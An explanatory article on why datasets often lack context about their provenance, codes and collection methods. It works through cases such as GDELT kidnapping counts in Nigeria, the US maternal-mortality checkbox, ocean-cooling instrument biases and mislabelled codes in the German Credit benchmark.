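# Why datasets rarely record their own provenance, quality and intended use, and how the missing context leads to misuse

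## Kinds of context that a dataset does not contain

A dataset is a collection of recorded values, usually a table in which each row is one thing observed (a patient, a clinic, a week) and each column is one thing measured about it. The people who make it are its producers, and those who analyse it are its users. To interpret the values, users also need to know the data's context, that is, who made the data, for whom, how, when and why.

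Producers write down some of a dataset's context, and the rest is lost unless somebody remembers it. Metadata is recorded information about a dataset, whether it is stored in the file, beside it or in a separate catalogue. A codebook gives the meaning of each variable and code, for example that 99 in the age column means "refused to answer". Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs have done to them since.

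Missing context matters most in reuse, when people analyse data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. A stranger lacks the producers' memory of the circumstances in which the data were collected. *Talking datasets* (2019), which reviews research on how people make sense of data, reports broad agreement that reuse without any context rarely goes well, but also that researchers still have trouble agreeing on what "context" covers.

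### Five numbers and three readings

Suppose a file holds the weekly cases of some illness at one clinic, and nothing else.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 42 | 0 | 85 | 41 |

A clinic's record of 0 cases in week 3 and 85 in week 4 could have at least three explanations. The counts may be accurate: nobody came in with the illness in week 3, and then an outbreak doubled the usual load. The clinic may have closed for a holiday in week 3 and staff may have entered that week's cases in week 4, so that 85 covers two ordinary weeks of about 42.5 each. Or the clinic may have seen patients as usual in week 3 but never sent its report, and the software entered 0 for the missing count.

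| Reading | Cases in each week | Mean | Slope of the best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dip, then outbreak | 40, 42, 0, 85, 41 | 41.6 | +4.5 a week |
| Closed week, counted later | 40, 42, 42.5, 42.5, 41 | 41.6 | +0.25 a week |
| Missing report | 40, 42, unknown, 85, 41 | 52 | +4.5 a week |

Five points are too few to justify fitting a line, but software will still fit one. The outbreak reading has the same mean as the closed-week reading, although only the outbreak is an emergency, and the same slope as the missing-report reading, although their means differ by a quarter. An analyst who checked only the mean or only the slope could confuse two of the readings without noticing.

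The mean of 52 may also be wrong, because dropping the 0 and averaging the other four weeks gives the same answer as assuming 52 cases in week 3. If the clinic actually had 41 cases that week, the five-week mean is 49.8, and if it had 80, the mean is 57.6.

The best guess may well be that the clinic was closed, because 85 is close to the total for two normal weeks. But that guess relies on what the analyst knows about clinics and holidays, and the five numbers fit other explanations equally well. An outbreak that began in week 3 and left the staff too busy to file a report would also produce a 0 followed by an 85. The receptionist could easily tell the analyst which explanation is right.

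There are real examples of both of the less obvious readings. Just before Thanksgiving 2020, the COVID Tracking Project, which compiled American pandemic figures, warned in *Daily COVID-19 Data Is About to Get Weird* that many measures would drop over the holiday and then rise. Becker's Hospital Review, in *COVID-19 data is about to flatten, drop and spike*, repeated the project's advice not to treat either change as evidence about the pandemic, and noted that Washington state planned to report no data from 23 to 30 November. The Arizona Department of Health Services also attributed a large jump in its new cases to a four-day weekend.

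Zeros can be ambiguous in data from District Health Information Software 2 (DHIS2), which clinics in many low- and middle-income countries use to file monthly totals. In Tanzania, the system replaces every zero with an empty cell because large numbers of zeros slowed the server, according to *Neonatal indicator data in Tanzania District Health Information System*. A blank may therefore mean "no cases" or "no report". That study, which measured how complete the reporting was, counted every blank as missing. *Sub-national stratification of malaria risk in mainland Tanzania* used the same national system but treated blanks in otherwise complete reports as true zeros. This rule is better supported because the study first checked that the clinic had submitted the form, though a clerk can submit a form and still skip a line. Both studies stated their assumption, but neither could use the blanks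 to test it.

*From test result to surveillance record* (Elmi, 2026), a review of malaria data in Africa, lists four things a blank may mean: no case occurred, the clinic did not offer the service, nobody counted, or the clinic failed to report. Reading every blank as zero understates the amount of malaria, but reading true zeros as missing makes the reporting look worse than it is.

### Seven kinds of context

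Several researchers have asked users what they need to know about other people's data. *Context from the data reuser's point of view* (Faniel, Frank and Yakel, 2019) identifies 12 types of context from a study of 105 social scientists, archaeologists and zoologists. *Information needs on research data creation* (Börjesson, Huvila and Sköld) identifies four from interviews with ten archaeologists and heritage professionals about how data are created. The list for laboratory work in *Reusing scientific data* (Jacobsen, 2010) includes the names of lead researchers, the equipment, the procedures, the limitations of the data and any conversions from raw to corrected values. The lists overlap a good deal, and merging them and adding update schedules gives about seven kinds of context.

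**Collection method** covers who or what got into the data and by what procedure. It is usually described in the methods section of a paper, separate from the data file. Akuze, Otieno and colleagues (2026), in *Data quality assessment of maternal and newborn indicators*, compared DHIS2 data from five African countries and found caesarean rates of 26 to 32% in Ghana, against a reference range of 5 to 15%. The Ghanaian data came only from hospitals, which receive the difficult births that smaller clinics refer to them. A user who saw only the column of rates might conclude that Ghanaian doctors operate far too often. Changes in method over time can be just as misleading. If clinics test more people for malaria, confirmed cases can rise even when the disease has not become more common. Elmi points out that a count of positive tests cannot distinguish more testing from more disease unless the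 clinics also report how many people they tested.

**The meaning of codes** belongs in a codebook. Without one, users assume that a label has its ordinary meaning. *The Data Hospital* (Scheurer, Porzel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "NA", which can be a missing value, a category in its own right or a code from a specialist field. Whole words can be ambiguous too. The World Health Organization defines perinatal deaths as stillbirths plus deaths in the first week of life, but Akuze and colleagues found that some countries enter only the first-week deaths under that heading. In a district with 70 stillbirths and 30 first-week deaths, stillbirths divided by perinatal deaths should be 0.7. Under the narrower definition the result is 70/30, or 2.3, which a user could mistake for a sign of a catastrophe or careless data entry.

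**Update frequency and revisions** are usually described on a web page or in a release notice. During the pandemic, the British government's daily number of new COVID-19 cases counted those reported to it in the previous 24 hours, some of which were days or even weeks old, as the John O'Groat Journal explained in *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do – and don't – tell us*. A user who lacks this context will mistake a late report for a recent infection, or incomplete figures at the end of a series for a decline. *Investigating rapid diagnostic testing in Kenya's health system, 2018–2020* lists as a limitation that some clinics may have filed their reports after the researchers downloaded the data. Submission dates would help, but Akuze and colleagues could not get them consistently from all five countries, so they had to leave timeliness out of their assessment.

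**Stakeholders** are the people who paid for the data, the people who recorded them and the people whom the data describe. A funding statement may name the first group, but often only specialists know about the other two. *Lost or found?* (2019), a survey of how researchers find and judge data, treats this "social information" as a separate category, which includes the producer's reputation and whether the user knows the producer personally. The common error is to treat the people in the records as the whole population. Elmi reports that in Senegal 92.7% of public health facilities used the national reporting system but only 15.3% of private ones did, so a "national" malaria figure mostly describes patients of public clinics. The recorders' motives also matter, because a clinic whose budget depends on its caseload has a reason to count doubtful cases, and the dataset will not show this.

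**Known limitations** are faults that a dataset's producers are already aware of. Some are reported at the end of a paper, but many stay in emails and in memory. *Methodological reflections on health system-oriented assessment of maternity care in 16 hospitals* describes analysts who had to ask the people who had gathered the statistics what the zeros and gaps meant. Some were true zeros. In other cases the hospital kept no such record, the hospital did not perform the procedure, or someone had entered the data incorrectly. In Uganda, a zero for assisted births meant that staff no longer considered vacuum extraction permissible and had stopped using forceps long before. An analyst who had not asked might have reported a sudden failure of emergency care or an unusual number of uncomplicated births.

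**Processing history** is the part of provenance that covers what happened to the values after collection. It may be recorded in program code, in a log or on a web page. For example, in October 2025 a government shutdown stopped the collection of prices for the Consumer Price Index, the main measure of inflation in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, explains on its page *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* that it carried old values forward. For rents, it copied the figures from April, when it had last surveyed the same homes, and so entered no change in rent for October.

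The effect lasted beyond that month. In a bureau article, *Counterfactual imputation approaches*, Bowman and Brown (2026) recalculated the index using several other ways of filling the gap. The published figures showed rents rising 2.56% over the year to March 2026, while the alternatives gave between 2.81% and 3.11%. In April the bureau surveyed the October homes again, and the published rate rose to 2.79%. A user who didn't know about the copied rents would see rent inflation picking up that spring, but under every alternative it stayed level or fell.

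**Intended use** explains why the producers made choices that look odd to anyone else. Their reasons are recorded in project proposals, software manuals and correspondence. For example, a reply to a puzzled user on the dhis2-users mailing list explains that the software has an option not to store zeros because health databases contain a great many of them and they hardly matter when one adds figures up. The clinic's total is 208 whether the system keeps the 0 or discards it. But discarding zeros distorts the mean and any measure of how many clinics reported, which researchers later wanted from the same records.

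Some producers record several of these kinds of context together, in structured documents such as datasheets or in the fields of a metadata standard. Otherwise, the user has to ask. In discussing "the data creators' advantage", *Why it takes a village to manage and share data* (2021) notes that a newcomer with a new question may need to contact the original producer, or even collaborate with them. According to *Searching Data* (2017), a review of how researchers look for data, experienced social scientists manage better with thin documentation, while novices especially need details of how the data were collected and coded.

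### Why the same values fit different processes

Before anyone analyses a table, someone has chosen what to count, when to count it, whom to leave out and how to record the result. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, calls this the data's "biography". Different biographies can produce identical tables, and the standard example in statistics is a table with missing values.

Let *Y* be an outcome with two values, say 1 if a patient has an infection and 0 if not. Let *R* be 1 if the file contains the patient's result and 0 if the result is missing. The patient has or does not have the infection either way, so *Y* exists even where *R* is 0; *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) builds this into its definitions. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, write the share of infected patients as

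Pr(*Y*=1) = Pr(*Y*=1 | *R*=1) · Pr(*R*=1) + Pr(*Y*=1 | *R*=0) · Pr(*R*=0)

The overall infection rate is the average of the rates among patients with and without a recorded result, weighted by each group's share of all patients. Suppose a clinic tests 100 patients and its file holds 80 results, 20 of them positive. The rate among patients with results is 25%, and they make up 80% of all patients, so they contribute 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 to the overall rate. The file does not contain the infection rate among the other 20 patients. If that rate is *q*, the overall rate is 0.20 + 0.20*q*.

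The same 80 recorded results can fit different overall rates, depending on why the other results are missing. If the laboratory lost a box of samples by accident, the missing patients probably resemble the others, so their rate (*q*) and the overall rate are both about 25%. If the missing patients felt well and never came back for the test, *q* may be near zero and the overall rate near 20%. If they were so ill that they went straight to hospital, *q* may be near 100% and the overall rate near 40%.

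Analysts often assume that the data are "missing at random", which means that, given everything recorded in the file, the probability of this particular pattern of gaps would have been the same whatever the missing values were. *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) explains why the observed data alone cannot, in general, refute this assumption. Because the assumption concerns values that nobody has, an analyst can support it only with outside knowledge of how the clinic lost the results.

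A larger file would not help. Sosa and Betancourt prove this for any case in which two states of the world would generate exactly the same records but have different true answers. If the answers were 20% and 40%, a method that worked in both states would, given enough data, nearly always have to give an estimate close to 20% and also nearly always give one close to 40%, from the same distribution of records. No method can do that, however much computing power it uses. Without further information, the analyst can report the range, which for this clinic is 20 to 40%.

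The table of weekly cases is harder to interpret. The analyst with 80 results out of 100 knows which 20 are missing, but the user of the clinic table does not know the value of *R* for week 3. A 0 that somebody counted looks the same as a 0 that stands for a lost report, so the user cannot tell whether anything is missing.

### Never recorded, not read, not yet known

Context can be missing from an analysis for reasons that call for different remedies. Sometimes the producers never recorded it. In a DHIS2 community forum thread, *WHO DQA tool and Zeros not storing in DHIS2*, a user learns that an administrator can switch on the storage of zeros, then asks about the zeros the system had not stored in earlier years. The setting only changes what the database keeps after it is switched on. To recover the earlier zeros, somebody would have to go back to the clinics' paper registers, if the clinics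 still have them.

Sometimes the context exists in writing and the user has not read it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its method for October 2025, the reasons for it, the direction of the likely error and the month in which the effect would end. In its tables, the bureau marks October with a dash and a footnote that the data are unavailable, but it explains the low annual rates that followed on another page. Someone who downloads the series for a chart can miss that explanation without being especially careless. More documentation would do little for that user, though a warning next to the affected numbers might help.

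Sometimes a dataset lacks context because nobody knows it yet. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that new COVID-19 infections in Britain seemed to be levelling off in early October 2020, after four days at around 7,000 a day. Then, overnight on Friday 2 October, officials found a technical fault. According to the *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*, from Public Health England, then the national health agency, 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October were missing from the daily figures, most of them from the last few days of that period. The government added them over the weekend, and the daily count rose to 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday.

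So the fault caused at least part of the levelling off, and part of the weekend's surge was a backlog, much like the clinic's 85. A user who downloaded the figures on 1 October and read all the documentation would still have been misled. Only a later correction could fix the error, and only users who checked the data again would see it.

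## Three findings that changed once the collection method was taken into account

Analysts sometimes have to withdraw or scale back a striking result after someone checks how the data were produced. Three well-documented cases are the reported surge in kidnappings in Nigeria, doubling of maternal deaths in the United States and sudden cooling of the oceans. In all three, the data were plentiful and public, and the arithmetic was not the problem.

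### Kidnappings in Nigeria, 2014

On 14 April 2014, the insurgent group Boko Haram abducted 276 schoolgirls from Chibok, a small town in north-eastern Nigeria. A few weeks later FiveThirtyEight, an American data journalism site, ran an article headlined "Kidnapping of Girls in Nigeria Is Part of a Worsening Problem". In it, Mona Chalabi reported 2,285 kidnappings in Nigeria in the first four months of the year, 151 of them on the day of the Chibok attack. A second post, dated 13 May, included an animated map of the kidnappings and a map of kidnappings per 100,000 people since 1982.

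The figures came from the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT), a free database that software compiles from the world's news. The software identifies sentences in which one party does something to another, and stores each event as a row with a date, two actors, an action and a place. In *GDELT*, Schrodt (2013), one of the database's creators, gave the example of a newspaper sentence about Iraqi leaders who criticised Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants, which the software turns into one row for the criticism and another for the bombing.

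Chalabi had counted every GDELT row coded as a kidnapping as a separate kidnapping. On 13 May Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users, objected on Twitter that the database is built on news reports and is unsuitable for tracking single events. *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, by Daniel Solomon for OpenNews, explains the objection and the errors the misreading caused.

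One problem was double counting. GDELT tries to merge reports of the same event by comparing the fields of their rows, so it can easily fail to match two reports that describe the event differently. Suppose reports of one abduction blame "Boko Haram", "gunmen" or "militants", call the victims "girls", "students" or "Nigerians", and give the place as Chibok, Borno state or just Nigeria. Those descriptions can combine in 27 ways, so the database could end up with 27 kidnappings. Chibok drew an enormous number of conflicting reports, which is probably how a single attack became 151 rows.

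So each row in GDELT is roughly a distinct description of an event in the news. Simpson's shorthand was that 649 kidnappings in the database meant 649 news stories about kidnappings. That is much more accurate than Chalabi's reading but not exact, because a separate column counts the articles that mention each event.

Growth in news coverage caused a larger error in the trend. According to Schrodt's slides, GDELT drew on three news agencies for the years from 1979 and added BBC Monitoring from 2000 and Google News from about 2002, after which the number of rows grew exponentially. Suppose Nigeria had 100 kidnappings a year, and each produced two rows in 2000 but ten in 2014. The count would rise from 200 to 1,000 even though the number of kidnappings had not changed. Predictive Heuristics, a forecasting blog, compared GDELT with ICEWS, an early-warning system developed for the US government.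 ICEWS is meant to record events rather than every report of them, and its event count stayed fairly stable while the number of news stories rose.

Chalabi first tried to correct the article by dividing the kidnapping rows by all the rows GDELT had recorded worldwide on the same day. This works if all news grows at the same pace, because the growth then doesn't change the share about Nigerian kidnappings. But it fails when the press becomes more interested in one subject, as it did after Chibok. If ten kidnappings a month used to get three reports each and now get 30 each, their share of world news rises almost tenfold even though there are still ten kidnappings. As Solomon notes, the adjusted figures largely reflect the habits of the international press and are a very poor measure of kidnapping in Nigeria.

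The map also misplaced some events. When a news report gives only the country as the location, GDELT assigns the event to the country's central point. Nigeria's central point is in Kaduna state, so the map showed Kaduna as one of the worst places for kidnapping. Kaduna did have violence, but Solomon writes that it was rarely on the scale of Borno or Kano, further north.

FiveThirtyEight then added an editor's note to the second post, which Salon reprinted in full. The site admitted to "many errors, some of them fundamental to the analysis". It acknowledged that it had no data on actual kidnappings and should have referred only to media reports of them, that the centre of the country was overrepresented, and that the animated map should not have appeared at all. The site therefore gave no corrected figure, and GDELT data could not show whether kidnappings rose in 2014. Solomon thought the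 published trend very unlikely because the graph showed far fewer kidnappings in the 2000s, when insurgents in the Niger Delta relied on kidnapping much more heavily than Boko Haram did.

Chalabi could have read the GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013), which had been out for nearly nine months. It explains the central-point rule and describes a column with which users can remove events located only by country, so the error on the map was avoidable. The codebook is less helpful on the growth of the news. It recommends adjusting for the changing volume of sources, but only in the entries for three columns that count mentions, sources and articles, which someone who simply counted rows could have skipped. It also calls every row an "event" and defines the date column as the date on which the event took place, which may encourage users to count rows without adjusting for the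 volume of news.

In slides from a September 2013 workshop, Schrodt was much blunter. He told users to be very careful with any analysis over time, and to warn others about false positives (rows for events that never happened), "even as they never fail to ignore this fact". But a journalist would have had to know that the slides existed. When the first article came out, a post on the project's own blog, *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014), recommended it as a "great timeline analysis". This was mostly a case of written context not reaching the user, although the producers share the blame for where they put it.

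GDELT now offers daily totals by country for the original version of its database. *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading* explains that users need these totals to compensate for the exponential growth in news, but they don't correct for false positives or duplicates. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier test in which, after duplicates were removed, only 21% of the working links behind GDELT's protest records led to a report of an actual protest. It adds that academic articles usually acknowledge the false positives but often use the data unfiltered. Joshi's *Global Database of Event, Language and Tone* reports 59,422 protest events in GDELT for India in 2016, compared with about 9,600 and 8,500 in two other datasets.

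### Maternal deaths in the United States, 2000–2020

In official American statistics, a maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy. The maternal mortality rate is the number of such deaths per 100,000 live births. Park, Bilinski and colleagues calculated this rate from death certificates for women aged 15 to 44 in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023* (2025), and got 9.66 for 2000 and 23.42 for 2020.

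Maternal mortality appeared to double in the United States, a rich country, while it fell in most of the world, so researchers looked for medical and social causes. *Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012* attributed 31.0% of the increase it could explain to obesity, 17.0% to diabetes and another 31.1% to a new death certificate.

The death certificate had changed because the old version missed maternal deaths. A doctor or coroner might record a stroke and never mention that the woman had given birth a month earlier. In 2003 a new standard certificate added a checkbox for whether the woman was pregnant when she died, or had been within the past 42 days or the past year. But each state runs its own death registration, so states adopted the checkbox at different times. The last did so in 2017, according to the National Center for Health Statistics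 (NCHS), the federal agency that publishes the official rate.

To see how this affects a national trend, suppose the true rate is always 10 in every state, and the checkbox adds 7 to the reported rate of any state that adopts it. If a share *s* of births is in states with the checkbox, the reported national rate is 10 + 7*s*.

| Share of births in states with the checkbox | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
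|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported national rate | 10 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 17 |

In any one state, the rate jumps by 7 in a single year, which would make most analysts suspicious. The national rate instead climbs steadily by 70%, as it might if mothers' health were slowly getting worse.

The table would look the same if the true rate had been 17 all along and the old certificates had missed 7 deaths per 100,000 births. The rise would still be false, but with the old figures too low instead of the new ones too high. Much of the later debate about maternal mortality is over how far each explanation is right.

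There is evidence for both. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a review of studies from several countries, found that death records correctly identified only about 61% of maternal deaths. It also concluded that the checkbox adds both real deaths that would otherwise be missed and false ones. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* reports that states' counts of maternal deaths almost doubled after they adopted the checkbox. It also reports that checks against other evidence found over-reporting of 21% in a study of four states and 50% in Texas.

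Maternal deaths are so rare that very few wrong ticks can produce numbers like these. Suppose 50,000 women of childbearing age die in a year from all causes, and certifiers wrongly mark one in 200 of them as pregnant. If every wrong tick led to a maternal classification, there would be 250 false maternal deaths. With about 3.75 million births a year, they would add 6.7 deaths per 100,000 births to the rate.

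The NCHS knew that its series had broken. The Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (2026) recounts that the agency published no official rate for 2008 through 2017 because states were reporting in different ways. When it resumed publication in January 2020, it also released a comparison showing that the rates for 2015 and 2016 were 20.9 and 21.8 with the checkbox, but would have been 8.7 in both years without it, close to the 2002 rate of 8.9. But the death records had remained public, and anyone could use them to calculate a rate for the missing years.

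Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal mortality in the United States*, tried to measure maternal deaths consistently from year to year. They counted a death as maternal only if the certifier had mentioned pregnancy among the causes of death, not if the pregnancy checkbox alone was ticked. *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox* reports that the rate under the official method rose by 144%, from 9.65 in 1999–2002 to 23.6 in 2018–2021. Under Joseph and colleagues' method, it went from 10.2 to 10.4. Medical Xpress' *Good news* (2024) reported that deaths from direct complications of pregnancy and birth declined.

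The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which includes the NCHS, rejected the study's conclusion. It told reporters that the alternative method was known to undercount maternal deaths substantially, because some are identified only through the checkbox. This is a good reason to doubt 10.4 as an estimate of the level of maternal mortality. It is a weaker reason to doubt the flat trend, because a method that misses the same proportion of deaths every year still gets the direction right. But the method could hide a real rise if it missed a larger share of deaths in later years, for example because certifiers stopped writing "pregnant" among the causes once they had a checkbox.

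Park and colleagues used the states' different adoption dates to estimate the size of the checkbox effect. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that have just adopted the checkbox with the change over the same period in states that have not. If the rate rose from 10 to 18 in the adopting states and from 10 to 11 in the others, they would attribute 1 of the 8 extra deaths to whatever was happening everywhere and the other 7 to the checkbox. This assumes that the rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can observe.

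The checkbox added an estimated 6.78 recorded deaths per 100,000 births, or 66% of the rise between 2000 and 2019, which leaves a rise of about 3.5. But the 95% confidence interval for the checkbox's share runs from 14% to 117%, which corresponds to a true change between a rise of 8.8 and a fall of 1.8. A real doubling therefore looks unlikely, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a modest rise from no rise.

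The second part of the study is more persuasive. Following Joseph and colleagues, Park and colleagues exclude deaths with vague cause codes, which multiplied after the checkbox was introduced. The rate for these unspecified deaths rose from 1.63 in 2000 to 13.18 in 2020. Without them, the overall rate rose from 8.03 to 10.24, an increase of 2.2 instead of 13.8. If complications had become far more common, the increase should have appeared mostly under specific complications, but it did not. The adjusted rate probably omits some maternal deaths, since one of the excluded codes covers existing illnesses that pregnancy made worse. Park and colleagues therefore use the adjusted rate to follow the trend, and they acknowledge that they do not know how the checkbox produces so many unspecified deaths.

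Other researchers think a real increase remains. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* points out that half the states had the checkbox by 2007 and that rates kept rising afterwards. This is weak evidence because the other half adopted it later, and the reported rate in the table above also keeps rising as adoption goes from 50% to 100%. The study also found that rates rose again from 2018 to 2019, when every state had the checkbox. This is stronger evidence, though it covers only a single year.

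The CDC also runs a separate surveillance system. Its specialists review each case using the death certificate, birth records and other documents, and they count deaths up to a year after pregnancy. The system's rate rose by 22.8% between 2000 and 2009 and then levelled off, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2025), a health policy foundation. This is some evidence of a modest early rise, but the system still starts from death certificates, so it is not fully independent of the checkbox.

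The checkbox does not explain the gap between Black and white women either, and both sides agree on this. On Park and colleagues' adjusted measure, the 2011–2019 rate was 20.51 among non-Hispanic Black women and 5.94 among non-Hispanic white women.

The checkbox does not explain the increase in 2021 either. The official rate rose from 23.8 in 2020 to 32.9 (1,205 deaths) in 2021, four years after the last state had changed its certificate. The adjusted rate also rose, from 10.24 to 18.86, before returning to 10.23 in 2022. Over the previous two decades, the usual measure had risen six times as much as the adjusted one, but in 2021 the official and adjusted rates rose by similar amounts, 9.1 and 8.6. The surveillance system also recorded nearly twice as many deaths in 2021 as in 2019. A user who distrusted every increase because of the checkbox would have missed a real rise in deaths, which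 researchers link mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) reports that the official count fell from 669 deaths in 2023 to 649 in 2024. Park and colleagues consider the standard definition safe for tracking trends from 2016 onwards, when their different measures begin to move together. "The numbers do not speak for themselves," said Seth Flaxman, the study's senior author, in Brown University's *U.S. maternal deaths doubled during COVID-19 pandemic* (2025).

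The checkbox's adoption dates were on record, but here too many users of the data did not take them into account. From reading about the checkbox, though, a user can learn only that the trend is suspect. Correcting the trend exactly would require knowing which of the women marked as pregnant really had been, and the national file does not record that.

### Cooling of the upper ocean, 2003–2005

The oceans absorb most of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, so climate scientists track their temperature closely. In *Recent cooling of the upper ocean*, Lyman, Willis and Johnson (2006) combined measurements from ships, buoys and drifting floats to estimate the heat in roughly the top 750 metres. They found that this layer had lost 3.2 (± 1.1) × 10²² joules between 2003 and 2005, about a fifth of the heat it had gained since the 1950s.

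The heat loss was equivalent to a drop of only about 0.03 °C in average temperature, since the top 750 metres of the ocean hold about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres of water and warming one cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4 million joules. An error of a few hundredths of a degree in the average would be enough to produce the entire apparent loss.

The researchers had considered sampling error. Instruments cover the ocean unevenly, so a few cold patches in well-measured regions could have distorted the average. They estimated that this error was too small to explain the cooling. Their calculation did not allow for possible differences between the readings of different types of instrument, and the mix of instruments was changing fast during those years.

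Until then, much of the data had come from expendable bathythermographs, probes that a ship's crew drops over the side. The probe sends back temperatures along a thin wire as it sinks. It has no depth gauge, so a formula estimates its depth from the time since it hit the water. If the probe falls more slowly than the formula assumes, its readings are recorded as deeper than they were. If it falls 3% more slowly, for example, a reading recorded at 400 metres really comes from 388. Where the water cools by 1 °C for every 100 metres, the temperature recorded for 400 metres is 0.12 °C too warm. Gouretski and Koltermann (2007), in *How much is the ocean really warming?*, compared these probes with more accurate instruments and found that the probes read 0.2 to 0.4 °C too warm on average.

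Around 2000, an international programme called Argo began deploying robotic floats across the ocean. Each float drifts at depth and rises to the surface about every ten days, measuring temperature, salinity and pressure on the way. The pressure gives the depth. In one type of float, a software fault matched temperatures with the wrong pressures, so readings from deeper water were recorded at shallower depths. Because deeper water is usually colder, these floats made the upper ocean look colder than it was.

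So the old probes read too warm, some of the new floats read too cold, and the new floats were replacing the old probes. Invented figures can show the effect on the average. Suppose the probes read 0.1 °C too warm, the faulty floats read 0.3 °C too cold, and all other instruments are exact.

| Year | Share from warm probes | Share from faulty floats | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 45% | 0% | +0.045 °C |
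| 2005 | 30% | 5% | +0.015 °C |

An ocean whose temperature never changed would appear to cool by 0.03 °C, the size of the reported loss. Half of that apparent cooling comes from the falling share of probes and half from the arrival of the faulty floats. As in the checkbox problem, a changing mixture of two ways of measuring produces a false trend, but here the trend is downwards. More floats would have reduced the sampling error without removing the bias.

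Josh Willis, one of the original authors, discovered the error when he compared the ocean measurements with satellite data, according to the NASA article *Correcting Ocean Cooling* (Lindsey, 2008). Sea level had kept rising, although water contracts as it cools, and satellites that measure the energy entering and leaving the Earth showed no matching loss of heat. Willis then checked the instruments separately and found a small group of floats whose readings were much colder than other data from the same period. Excluding their data removed most of the apparent cooling, and the search for the cause of the rest led to the probes.

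In *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"* (2007), Willis, Lyman and colleagues attributed most of the cooling to the two biases, in about equal parts. They published a fuller analysis, *In situ data biases and recent ocean heat content variability*, in 2009. With the biased profiles removed, the upper ocean showed no significant warming or cooling between 2003 and 2006. The data no longer supported the rapid cooling, but three years was too short a time, for a signal this small, to conclude that global warming had stopped.

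More reading would not have kept the float fault from affecting the 2006 paper, because nobody knew about the fault yet. The missing COVID-19 cases in England in autumn 2020 were similar in this respect. The probes are a less clear-cut example. Oceanographers had already revised the formula for the probes' falling speed in the 1990s, but had not established how much error remained.

The Argo data did record which float had made each profile, so once Willis and colleagues knew which floats were faulty, they could discard only the affected profiles. Many of the older probe records don't include the model of probe, and researchers who want to correct them first have to work out which model it probably was.

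## Machine learning datasets misread for want of documentation

Machine learning researchers fit programs, called models, to recorded examples so the models can predict new cases. They compare methods by testing them on the same few public datasets, known as benchmarks, so a single mistake about a benchmark can turn up in dozens of studies.

Two of the three examples below come from research on algorithmic fairness, which examines whether models treat groups of people, such as men and women, differently. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles from this field, published between 2014 and 2021, and found the Adult income data in 118 of them and the German Credit data in 35. The third example is the X-ray collections that researchers assembled in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

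### German Credit and the meaning of codes

Each of the 1,000 rows in German Credit describes a loan that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Twenty columns describe the borrower and the loan, and models are trained to predict another column, which records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time.

Walter Häußler used the data in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. Fabris and colleagues think that Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg later gave them to Statlog, a European research project, and that someone at Strathclyde University passed them to a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. The archive's page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), has an English table of codes, much of which is wrong.

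In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping, of Beuth University in Berlin, published a correction based on another copy of the data and several German-language sources. Some of the old labels meant nearly the opposite of the correct ones. The corrected version is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019).

| Column | Label in the 1994 table | Corrected label for the same borrowers |
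|---|---|---|
| Checking account | No checking account | Balance of at least 200 marks |
| Credit history | Critical account, or credits at other banks | All credits at this bank paid back duly |
| Foreign worker | Yes | No |

The reversed foreign-worker label made it seem that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a regional German bank were German. The error in the column that combines sex and marital status did the most harm to fairness research. The numbers of borrowers here are calculated from the percentages that Fabris and colleagues report.

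| Code | Borrowers | 1994 table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Divorced, separated or married woman, or single man |
| 3 | 548 | Single man | Married or widowed man |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed man | Single woman |
| 5 | 0 | Single woman | (no such code) |

The two tables suggest how the error arose. Code 2 had two meanings. If somebody wrote each meaning on its own line and then numbered the lines, "single man" would become code 3 and every later label would move down by one, which gives exactly the 1994 table. This is only a guess, but it would also explain why the bank seemed to have lent to 548 single men and no single women.

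Researchers who follow the 1994 table count the 310 borrowers with code 2 as women and the other 690 as men. The 690 include the only 92 borrowers who are certainly women. None of the 310 is certain to be a woman, because code 2 also covers single men, and relabelling cannot fix this because the file does not record which borrowers they are.

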